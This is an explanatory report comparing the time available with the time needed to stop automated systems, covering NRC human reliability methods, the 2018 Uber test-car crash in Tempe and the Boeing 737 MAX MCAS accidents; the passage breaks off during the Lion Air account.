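# Time available and time needed to stop automated systems in documented accidents

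## How time available and time needed are measured

Automated systems drive cars, trim aircraft, trade shares, distribute software updates and, more recently, carry out long computer tasks as AI agents. When one goes wrong, a person or a backup system can often prevent harm by stopping it soon enough. The time available runs from a stated starting event until stopping can no longer prevent the harm in question. The time needed is how long it takes to notice the fault, work out what it is, choose a response, carry it out, and wait for the system to reach a safe state, in which it does no further harm. If the time needed is longer than the time available, the harm happens even if nobody makes a mistake.

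Switching a system off does not always put it in a safe state. Operators who shut down a reactor still have to cool it because the fuel keeps giving off heat, and a pilot cannot make a faulty aircraft safe by cutting all power on board.

Nuclear engineers compare time available with time needed as part of human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at a task on which a plant's safety depends. Many US plants rely on operators to walk to a valve or breaker during a fire and set it by hand, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to judge whether they would get there in time. The NRC's 2006 draft guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility And Reliability Of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), gives criteria for that judgement. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute later produced guidelines on human reliability in fires, NUREG-1921 (NRC, 2012).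 *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) then set out a general method for NRC staff. The NRC describes the method as technology-neutral, and it also works on short timescales. NRC staff applied it to a confined-space scenario with 60 seconds available.

### From fault to safe state

The IDHEAS-ECA timeline, which its developers adapted from NUREG-1921, starts with the event, for instance when a reactor trips (shuts down automatically). Four durations matter from that point on.

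- The system time window runs from the start of the event until the action would no longer do any good. For a reactor the end point is typically core damage, and engineers work out the length from calculations of heat and water flow.
- The delay runs from the start until the plant produces a cue, such as an alarm or a gauge reading, and the operators acknowledge it.
- Diagnosis time, which the NRC calls cognition time, covers detecting the relevant indications, understanding them and deciding what to do.
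- Execution time covers carrying out the decision, including the walk to the equipment, collecting tools and putting on protective clothing.

The comparison needs two sums and a ratio:

time available = system time window − delay

time needed = diagnosis time + execution time

time margin = (time available − time needed) / time needed

In a hypothetical case, a pump fails, and after 30 minutes the operators can no longer save the equipment it was cooling. The alarm sounds 5 minutes after the failure, so the time available is 25 minutes. The operators take 8 minutes to diagnose the fault and 6 to act, so the time needed is 14 minutes. The margin is the 11 spare minutes divided by the 14 needed, or 79%.

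The NRC tells analysts to count execution as lasting until the plant reaches the intended condition. Operators who must cool a reactor below a certain temperature may turn the controls in a minute and then wait far longer for the water to cool, and that wait counts. Likewise, the time needed to stop any automated system includes any delay between pressing the stop button and the system stopping.

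For accidents with automated systems, the sequence can usefully be divided into detection, diagnosis and actuation. In detection, a person or a monitor registers that something is wrong. In diagnosis, someone understands the fault well enough to choose an action and decides to act. Actuation runs from the stop command or control input until the system is in a safe state. Detection doesn't fit neatly into the nuclear timeline, because the NRC counts the wait for an alarm as part of the delay and the reading of instruments after the alarm as part of cognition time.

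The choice of starting event changes the percentage margin. Starting the clock at the pump failure instead of the alarm adds the five-minute delay to both the time available and the time needed, making them 30 and 19 minutes. The slack is still 11 minutes, but the margin drops from 79% to 58% of the time needed. A percentage margin therefore means little unless its starting event is stated. An intervention window, the time available in a particular accident, also needs a stated start and end.

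### Time needed as a spread of values

Fourteen minutes is a single figure, but crews' times vary. The NRC notes that most crews finish an action in around the same time, while a few take much longer. A lognormal distribution has roughly that shape. The logarithm of the time follows the ordinary bell curve, so no time can be negative and the slow side has a long tail. The median and a measure of spread called sigma define the distribution.

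Suppose the median crew in the invented case needs 14 minutes and sigma is 0.4. About two thirds of crews then finish between 9 and 21 minutes. The natural logarithm of 25/14 is 0.58, and dividing it by 0.4 puts a 25-minute deadline 1.45 standard deviations above the median. On a bell curve, about 7% of crews would miss that deadline, even though it allows 79% more time than the median crew needs.

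The value of 0.4 is illustrative. The NRC offers 0.28 as a default, which would cut the share of late crews to about 2%. But that default comes from actions inside nuclear control rooms, and the agency warns that it may be too optimistic for work elsewhere in a plant. An earlier version of the method, *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017), assumed that crews had trained together within fixed team structures and work processes. Response times would presumably vary more among people facing an unfamiliar software fault with no rehearsed procedure.

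The lognormal shape is also used partly for convenience. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried four shapes on recorded completion times and found that the lognormal fitted best, which is why the NRC recommends it. In *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2024) examined single tasks, using simulator data from students and professional operators, and found that only some followed a lognormal curve. One followed a different skewed curve (the Weibull), and others needed a mathematical transformation before any standard curve would fit.

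In its 2006 fire guide, the NRC calls an action feasible if operators can perform it within the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so dependably under varying conditions. In the guide's example, a crew succeeds once in three attempts, which proves the action feasible but leaves its reliability in doubt. An accident record is even weaker evidence of reliability, because it gives one value of the time needed, for the people who were there, and cannot show how many others would have succeeded.

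Lateness is only part of the failure probability. The NRC calculates separately the chance that people make an error although they have enough time, for instance by misreading the situation, and combines the two:

probability of failure = 1 − (1 − probability of error) × (1 − probability of being late)

Adding an assumed 5% chance of error to the 7% chance of lateness above gives a total chance of failure of about 12%. The lateness term assumes that crews work at a normal pace, and errors they make because they feel rushed count in the error term. A short window can therefore increase both terms, since slow crews may not finish in time and crews that hurry may make mistakes.

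### Why the NRC compares two distributions

The time available is uncertain too. The same fault can develop faster or slower depending on the state of the plant, and the calculations behind the window are imperfect. The NRC therefore asks for a distribution on each side and computes the chance that a time drawn from one exceeds a time drawn from the other:

P(late) = ∫ [1 − F_needed(t)] × f_available(t) dt

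For each window length t, the first factor is the share of crews who have not finished by t, and the second is how likely that window is. The integral adds up the products of these two factors over all window lengths.

If both distributions are lognormal, the integral equals the area under the standard normal curve above z, where z is the logarithm of the ratio of median time available to median time needed, divided by the square root of the sum of the two squared sigmas. In the invented case, giving the 25 minutes a sigma of 0.2 raises the share of late crews from 7% to about 10%.

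The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. In the NRC's worked example, half of crews finish within 20 minutes and 95% within 24, while the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. The result depends heavily on how the analyst treats the time available.

| Treatment of time available | Probability of being late |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.013% |
| Lognormal | 0.29% |
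| Gamma | 0.29% |
| Normal | 0.59% |
| Weibull | 2.5% |

Fixing the time available at 30 minutes gives a risk estimate more than twenty times lower than the lognormal calculation, because losing a few minutes raises the risk far more than gaining a few lowers it. About 2% of crews run out of time at 25 minutes. Almost none do at 30, so extending the time to 35 makes little difference. The NRC's software allows a single value for the time available, with a warning that the result will be too low, but does not allow one for the time needed.

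The example also shows that a margin alone is a poor guide to how often crews are late. Its medians give a margin of 50%, smaller than the 79% of the invented case, yet its crews are late far less often because their times vary much less. The Weibull row shows that assuming a different shape for the distribution of time available changes the result almost ninefold, and nobody has enough data to say which shape is right.

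Suh (2021) notes that analysts usually enter a single best estimate of the time available when they study how core damage comes about, but argues that analyses of what follows core damage must allow for uncertainty in the physics. The time available also depends on earlier actions, because a crew that deals with one problem quickly has more time for the next. In November 2025 the NRC (2025) was still inviting comments on its guidance for dependence between actions.

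### What experts could say about the estimates

Measurements for these distributions are scarce. In 2004 the NRC was planning a rule on manual actions during fires and wanted to know how much longer a real response takes than a rehearsed one. Its staff found no data they could use directly and judged the existing standard on minimum operator response times too broad for the purpose, so they asked six specialists instead.

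The panel first considered a fire that could open relief valves and drain a reactor's cooling system. A rehearsed response took 9 minutes: 5 to find the fire and 4 to send someone to a cabinet to pull the fuses. Each expert privately added time for what a rehearsal leaves out. Their first answers ranged from 1 to 30 extra minutes, which narrowed to between 9 and 18 after they compared their reasons. In a later case, a 24-minute sequence with two operators in different rooms, their totals ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. The added time allowed for things like a stiff valve wheel, water on the floor, breathing masks, and colleagues starting from the far end of the plant.

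The panel decided that the time available should be at least twice the rehearsed time. The NRC abandoned the rule but kept the exercise as an appendix to the fire guide, where it cautions that the exercise does not mean analysts should always show a factor of two. If crews' times follow a lognormal curve with the rehearsed time as the median, allowing twice that time leaves about 0.7% of crews late at the NRC's default sigma of 0.28, and about 4% at 0.4. The panel had in mind roughly a 1% chance of failure, so its factor suits practised control-room crews but looks too small for people whose times vary more.

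*Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a two-and-a-half-hour workshop in July 2022 at which six specialists, four of them from the NRC, discussed how analysts estimate the time available and the time needed. One participant suggested that analysts need distributions only for cases in between the clear ones, and the others adopted this rule. A case is clear if the time needed is plainly longer than the time available or plainly far shorter.

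The participants were less comfortable about the time available. They named more sources of uncertainty than the NRC's guidance acknowledged and called for a new study on how to build its distribution. Two senior specialists also raised doubts by email. One thought the main uncertainty came from how analysts use the results of a few computer runs, whereas the guidance attributed it to the inputs to those runs. Coles and colleagues also record a warning that starting from a single value pulls the estimate towards it, and that it is better to set the minimum and maximum first and work inwards. The 2004 panel started from a rehearsed time and added minutes to it, so its factor of two may be low.

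### Harm at one moment and harm that accumulates

These calculations need an end point for the time available. In a collision, it is the moment of impact, because a stop prevents the collision only if it takes full effect before then. The end point also depends on which harm the investigator is considering. A driver who brakes too late to miss a pedestrian may still slow the car enough for the pedestrian to live, so the time available to prevent a death can be slightly longer than the time available to prevent a collision.

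When a faulty trading program loses money every minute, stopping it is worthwhile for as long as it runs. Under the NRC's definition, time available ends when action no longer helps, which in this case would be when there was nothing left to lose. The time available can therefore be defined only after someone chooses the amount of loss that marks its end.

Suppose a trading program loses $2 million a minute and the firm that owns it can survive a loss of $50 million. The time available, counted from the first bad trade, is 25 minutes. If the firm needs 14 minutes from that point to stop the program, it has the same 79% margin as the crew with the failed pump, but it still loses $28 million. Finishing a minute earlier within the margin would make no difference to the pump crew, but it would save the firm $2 million, whether or not the firm was ever in danger of failing. For losses like these,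 the rate of harm multiplied by the time taken to stop is the more useful figure, and the margin matters mainly for whether the firm survives.

### Three well-known figures on three clocks

Accounts of automation failures often quote three durations. One is the 1.3 seconds before an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Another is the few minutes that Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, flew with a faulty sensor in 2019. The longest is the 45 minutes during which the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders to the stock market in 2012. These durations seem to measure how long people had to step in, ranging from hardly any time to plenty.

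These three figures measure different things. The Tempe figure is the time left after the car's software recognised an emergency, so it excludes everything before that. The Flight 302 figure runs from the fault to the impact, so it covers the whole system time window, including the delay before the problem was recognised. Knight's 45 minutes is the time the firm took to stop, so it measures time needed and does not show when stopping would have been too late.

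The length of the invented pump failure depends on where the measurement starts and ends. It lasts 25 minutes from the alarm to the harm, the measure used for Tempe; 30 minutes from the fault to the harm, the measure used for Flight 302; and 19 minutes from the fault to the stop, the measure used for Knight.

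## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and self-driving software. The software had been driving for 19 minutes. An Uber employee, known as the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

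The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the software's records and a video of the operator. Investigators could therefore time what the software and the operator each did during the same few seconds.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The times in this table come from the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

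| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, assumed stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, assumed stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, expected to drive along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
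| 2.6 | Bicycle, assumed stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, expected to ride along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alert sounds | |
| 0.02 | | Steers left, which disengages the software |
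| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The radar detected Herzberg early, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The software then had to predict her path, using the object's tracking history (its previous locations) and a goal that depended on the object's type. For example, it would normally predict that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

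Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated Herzberg as a new object. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it assumed she was standing still. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted she would travel along the lane beside the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, although she was walking steadily towards it.

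The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Doing so might have helped, but Uber had not programmed it to predict by default that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross the road. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected something partly in the car's lane and planned to pass it on the right. Herzberg was walking from left to right, so the plan would have taken the car towards where she was heading. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the plan no longer worked.

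Of the 5.6 seconds between first detection and impact, 4.4 seconds (79%) passed before the software recognised an emergency. It then suppressed braking for another second (18%). The operator steered 0.18 seconds (3%) after the alert, leaving 0.02 seconds (less than 0.5%) before impact. Most of the time went on diagnosis, rather than detection or actuation.

### The one-second pause

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.71 g, or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). At 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s².

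In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but received no alert when the second began. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

If the danger remained after the pause, the software calculated whether braking within its two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to reduce the speed of an impact.

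Under these rules, the software would brake hard after the pause in few situations. By definition, an emergency required more braking than the limits allowed. A second later, a car travelling at 44 mph is 20 metres closer and has to brake even harder. The required braking could therefore fall within the limits only if the hazard had moved away or the software's initial assessment had been wrong. If a real obstacle stayed in the way, Uber depended on the operator.

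The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable in software still under development. It criticized Uber for combining the pause with software that did not brake when braking could no longer prevent a collision.

The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, notes that a slight communication delay makes it unclear whether the gradual slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. The car slowed from about 45 to 39 mph over the last few seconds, but it was already decelerating for a planned right turn at the next junction.

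### Where the 1.3 seconds comes from

The familiar figure of 1.3 seconds comes from the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, two months after the crash. According to the report, the sensors first detected the pedestrian about 6 seconds before impact, and the software determined that it needed emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact. News coverage such as Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) repeated both numbers.

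In November 2019 the NTSB's final report changed these times to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds. It also changed the stated threshold for emergency braking from 6.5 m/s² to 7 m/s². The preliminary report had described the system as not designed to alert the operator, but the final report records an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

The difference between 1.2 and 1.3 seconds matters little for most purposes. Either figure leaves out the 4.4 seconds that came before.

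### The latest moment to brake

Whether 1.2 seconds was enough depends on how hard the car could brake. This report's own calculation assumes a car travelling at a steady 44 mph (19.7 m/s) with brakes that respond instantly.

A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which it would cover in *v*/2*a* seconds without braking. To stop short of Herzberg, the Uber car therefore had to start braking at least *v*/2*a* seconds before it would otherwise have hit her. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) on that road. At a speed of 19.7 m/s, this gives 19.7 / (2 × 9.0), or about 1.1 seconds.

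Under the software's limits, the car has to start braking earlier to stop in time. If it brakes at 7 m/s² instead of 9.0 m/s², it has to start 1.4 seconds before impact. If the deceleration also builds up at no more than 5 m/s³, the car travels 25 metres before it reaches full deceleration and another 16 metres before it stops. An unbraked car at 44 mph covers those 41 metres in about 2.1 seconds, so braking has to start that long before impact.

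| Braking | Latest start before unbraked impact | Speed at impact if braking starts at 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 g at once | 1.1 s | Stops in time |
| 7 m/s² at once | 1.4 s | 17 mph |
| 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ | 1.6 s | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ | 2.1 s | 35 mph |

When the software recognised the emergency, full braking could have stopped the car with about a tenth of a second to spare. But brakes take a fraction of a second to build force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, though much more slowly. Within the software's own limits, it was already about 0.9 seconds too late to stop.

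Removing the one-second pause alone would therefore have achieved little. A car that started braking at 1.2 seconds but kept to both limits would still have been doing about 35 mph when it reached her. The limit on how fast braking builds added about 0.7 seconds to the stopping time, twice as much as the limit on how hard the car could brake. The third row of the table uses the build-up limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash.

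In the UT Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, similarly estimated from the preliminary figures that braking could have slowed the car from 43 to 24 mph over the 1.3 seconds. That matches braking at about 6.5 m/s² for exactly 1.3 seconds. But a braking car takes longer to reach the pedestrian, which gives it more time to slow down. Allowing for this lowers the estimated impact speed to about 15 mph.

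The NTSB used a more cautious method to work out how long a driver would have had to react. It calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop at 0.92 g, and subtracted all of that from the time before impact. (The match with the 2.1 seconds in the table is a coincidence.) A car braking steadily to a stop takes twice as long to cover the distance as a car that keeps its speed, so braking would have delayed the car's arrival at the point of impact. The NTSB's method doesn't account for this delay, so it gives the driver about a second less than the arithmetic above. That leaves some room for slow brakes, or for a driver who doesn't press the pedal fully at first.

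### The operator's five seconds

Uber was relying on the operator to catch the software's mistakes, but she looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up only about 1 second before it. She was therefore looking away for the whole 4.4 seconds in which the software failed to predict Herzberg's path.

After looking up, the operator took about a second to steer and about 1.7 seconds to brake. With the same delay before braking, she would have had to look up about 2.8 seconds before impact to stop the car in time. This estimate is rough because she steered first and the collision may have affected how quickly she braked.

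The alert is very unlikely to have helped the operator. It sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when she was already looking at the road. She began to steer 0.18 seconds after the alert, probably in response to what she saw. Even if the alert had sounded at the start of the pause, it would have come only about 0.2 seconds before she looked up on her own.

The NTSB also asked what an attentive driver could have done. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was finishing a curve before emerging from under a highway bridge, and drivers in a curve tend not to look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight section 3.9 seconds and 243 feet (74 metres) before impact, just as Herzberg entered the next lane. An attentive driver would normally have been scanning that part of the road.

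The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection. It rounded this range to 2 to 4 seconds and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The less cautious calculation above gives a range of about 2.8 to 4.5 seconds.

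Both ranges hold only if a driver could see Herzberg in the dark. On the car's forward-facing video, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. If drivers could see no better than the camera, they would have had about 0.9 seconds to react before even full braking would have been too late, and many would not have reacted that quickly.

The NTSB judged that the camera made the road look darker than it was. Four nights after the crash, Tempe police placed an officer in similar dark clothing, with a bicycle, along Herzberg's likely route. Another officer, driving the same car, could see the first from 637 feet (194 metres) before the collision point. The driver was going 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test is better evidence of the lighting than of how soon an unsuspecting driver would have noticed Herzberg. NTSB investigators at the site also found that the streetlights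 lit Herzberg's path well enough.

An operator supervising software also has a harder decision than an ordinary driver. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so even an attentive operator had to judge whether the car was about to respond by itself. The tablet on the dashboard showed the route and the car's movement, but it did not show that the software kept changing its classification. In experiments, the time drivers take to regain control from automated cars varies widely, and a range of 2 to 4 seconds would not have covered every driver.

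### Automation complacency

The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction. Records from her phone's streaming services showed that a television programme had been playing throughout the drive, and the video showed her repeatedly looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone.

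She was looking down there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. A 5-second glance can take all of a window of 2 to 4 seconds, while a short glance takes only part of it.

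The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, usually because it rarely fails. It cited research on subjects including industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation accidents. People are worse at spotting failures in systems that rarely fail, so making automation more reliable can make its human supervisor less effective. She had completed the test route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

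Sumwalt (2019) made the same point about ordinary drivers of partly automated cars in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a US Senate committee as chairman of the NTSB. He said they often disengage from driving while the automation is on, sometimes for long periods, because people are bad at watching passively.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. These findings are slightly at odds. If distraction is a typical result of the job, Uber should have expected operators to be looking away sometimes when the software failed, and should not have relied on the attentive driver's 2 to 4 seconds.

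Uber also knew that some operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, retrained nine of them and dismissed the others. The true number could have been much higher, because Uber checked recordings from the inward-facing cameras in its cars infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Nobody had reported this operator, and the NTSB found no sign that Uber had looked at her recordings before the crash.

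Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. After a tablet made recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, were using two people per car. The NTSB believed that a second person might spot a hazard the driver missed, and that their presence reminded the driver to pay attention. Working alone, the operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

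### The Volvo system that Uber had switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, a Volvo system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of a collision, and brake if the driver did not respond. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was in control.

Press accounts sometimes confused the two systems. The 2018 Fortune article reported that Volvo's system was disabled because of the risk of erratic behaviour, but in the preliminary report Uber gave that reason for restricting emergency braking by its own software. The University of Texas article attributed the decision at 1.3 seconds to Volvo's system, which was switched off at the time. In the final report, Uber and Volvo explained that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brake controller also had no way to choose between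 commands from the two systems.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using the car's known position and speed and 20 versions of Herzberg's movement with different walking speeds and crossing angles. In the simulations, City Safety warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car didn't need to stop to avoid her.

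Braking at 1.4 seconds before impact is only 0.2 seconds earlier than when Uber's software recognised the emergency. Volvo's system gained far more by acting at once, because Uber's software then waited a second. Starting at 1.4 seconds is also consistent with the braking calculation, since it leaves about 0.3 seconds for the braking force to build up before the 1.1-second deadline for a full stop.

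The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In the model, the system detected that she was on a collision course at a distance of 50 metres, which a car at 44 mph covers in 2.5 seconds, and gave the warning immediately. If the real sensors had needed to be 10 metres closer to detect the danger at night, the warning would have come half a second later.

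The simulation results also look better than the system's stated limits would allow. The NTSB describes its pedestrian function as working at up to 43 mph and reducing speed by up to 28 mph. The car was traveling at almost 44 mph 1.5 seconds before impact, just above that range, and even from 43 mph, a 28 mph reduction would have left it at 15 mph. If those limits applied, it is hard to see how the simulated car slowed to less than 10 mph, let alone avoided so many collisions.

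Physical tests partly support the simulation. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course at the correct speed, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. A Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds of up to 37 mph in tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme, somewhat slower than the car in Tempe. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said in Claims Journal (2018) the system would have prevented the collision or made it less severe, but he was more cautious about whether Herzberg would have lived.

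On this evidence, City Safety would very probably have reduced the impact speed. The 17 successes out of 20 are weaker evidence because they show how the outcome varied with Herzberg's walking but do not account for sensor errors.

### Uber's later changes

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Some of the changes it had made by then had been planned before the crash.

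The software now kept an object's tracking history when the classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second pause and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the severity of an impact. It raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also changed its radar frequencies so that City Safety could stay on, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority.

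Two people again rode in each car. A new camera monitored the person in the driver's seat, sounded a chime if they looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

The lower speed and quicker build-up of braking let the car start braking much later and still stop in time. The calculated deadline was 2.1 seconds before impact at 44 mph with the old limits. It is about 1.0 second at 25 mph with the new jerk limit and braking still capped at 7 m/s². Removing the pause saves another second in an emergency.

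Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The car could then have stopped with steady braking of about 2.5 m/s², roughly a third of the software's limit, and would never have reached the point that Uber defined as an emergency.

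Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so the result does not show how well the software would have handled other pedestrians. Uber also reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms in new road tests without the pause. Those tests took place at up to 25 mph, and the car in Tempe had been travelling at about 45 mph, so they did not settle whether Uber could do without the pause at higher speeds.

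## Three Boeing 737 MAX flights with the same fault, 2018 and 2019

On three Boeing 737 MAX flights between October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The first flight landed safely. The second, Lion Air Flight 610, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The third, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. These pilots had minutes to act, whereas Uber's operator in Tempe had seconds. The Ethiopian crew found the right switch within 40 seconds of the software's first command but could not prevent the crash.

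### How pilots trim a 737

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the tail. The elevator is a hinged surface along its rear edge that moves when a pilot pushes or pulls the control column. Pulling raises the nose, but holding the column back is tiring. Pilots therefore trim the aircraft, which means changing the angle of the whole stabilizer until the aircraft flies as they want with no force on the column. If the stabilizer is far from that angle, the aircraft is mistrimmed and a pilot has to keep pulling or pushing.

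An electric motor moves the stabilizer. Pilots control the motor with switches on the control wheel, and the autopilot and other software can control it too. Pilots can also move the stabilizer by hand, by folding a handle out of a trim wheel in the cockpit and cranking it. Fifteen turns of the trim wheel move the stabilizer by one unit, or one degree. More units mean more nose-up trim, and Flight 302 took off at about 5.6 units.

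Two cutout switches are near the pilots' flap lever. Moving either one to the cutout position removes power from the stabilizer motor. The software can then no longer move the stabilizer, but the pilots also lose electric trim and can trim only by turning the wheel by hand.

### What MCAS did with a faulty sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that countered the tendency by moving the stabilizer to push the nose down.

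MCAS activated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was above a threshold. It used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Each input moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second for up to about 10 seconds, for a maximum of roughly 2.5 units.

Pilots could stop or reverse an MCAS input with their electric trim switches. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS checked the angle of attack again and, if it was still high, began another input. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020), from the Ethiopian investigation, explains that this design assumed pilots would trim fully back to neutral. With a sensor stuck on a high reading, each use of the trim switches led to another MCAS input. A short correction could therefore be worse than none, because two seconds of electric trim recovered less than half a unit and allowed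 MCAS to move the stabilizer another 2.5 units nose down.

On other 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupts any command that trims the nose down. Boeing disabled this interruption while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work even when the pilot was pulling back. MCAS could also trim the nose further down than the pilots could with their own switches. With the flaps up, those switches cannot move the stabilizer below 3.85 units, but on Flight 302 MCAS moved it to 0.4 units.

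### The two Lion Air flights

The aircraft that crashed as Flight 610 had the same fault on its previous flight, when different pilots were flying it. This account comes from the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), which relies on *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018), the preliminary report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT.

On that earlier flight, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on at liftoff and stayed on until landing. The captain's instruments also showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's.

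Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds and the crew trimmed it back up. They countered several more inputs the same way before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then moved the switches to cutout. When he moved them back to normal, the problem returned almost immediately, which helped confirm the diagnosis, and he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

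This crew used the cutout switches after more MCAS inputs than the Ethiopian crew, who used them after two. But this crew had first countered the inputs with electric trim, so the aircraft was presumably close to trim when they cut power to the electric trim, and they would have needed to make only small adjustments with the manual trim wheel.

The captain told an engineer about the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and about a warning light for the elevator system. The NTSB's list of what he reported does not include the automatic trimming. According to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the defect entry was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault. The next crew had to diagnose it themselves.

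On Flight 610, the pilots countered two MCAS inputs and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS could not act with the flaps extended, but the pilots had little chance of knowing this because Boeing had not told them about the system. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times over the next 6 minutes, or at least once every 18 seconds on average. The pilots responded to each input with electric trim, which works only when the cutout switches are in the normal position. They did not fully counter the last few inputs.

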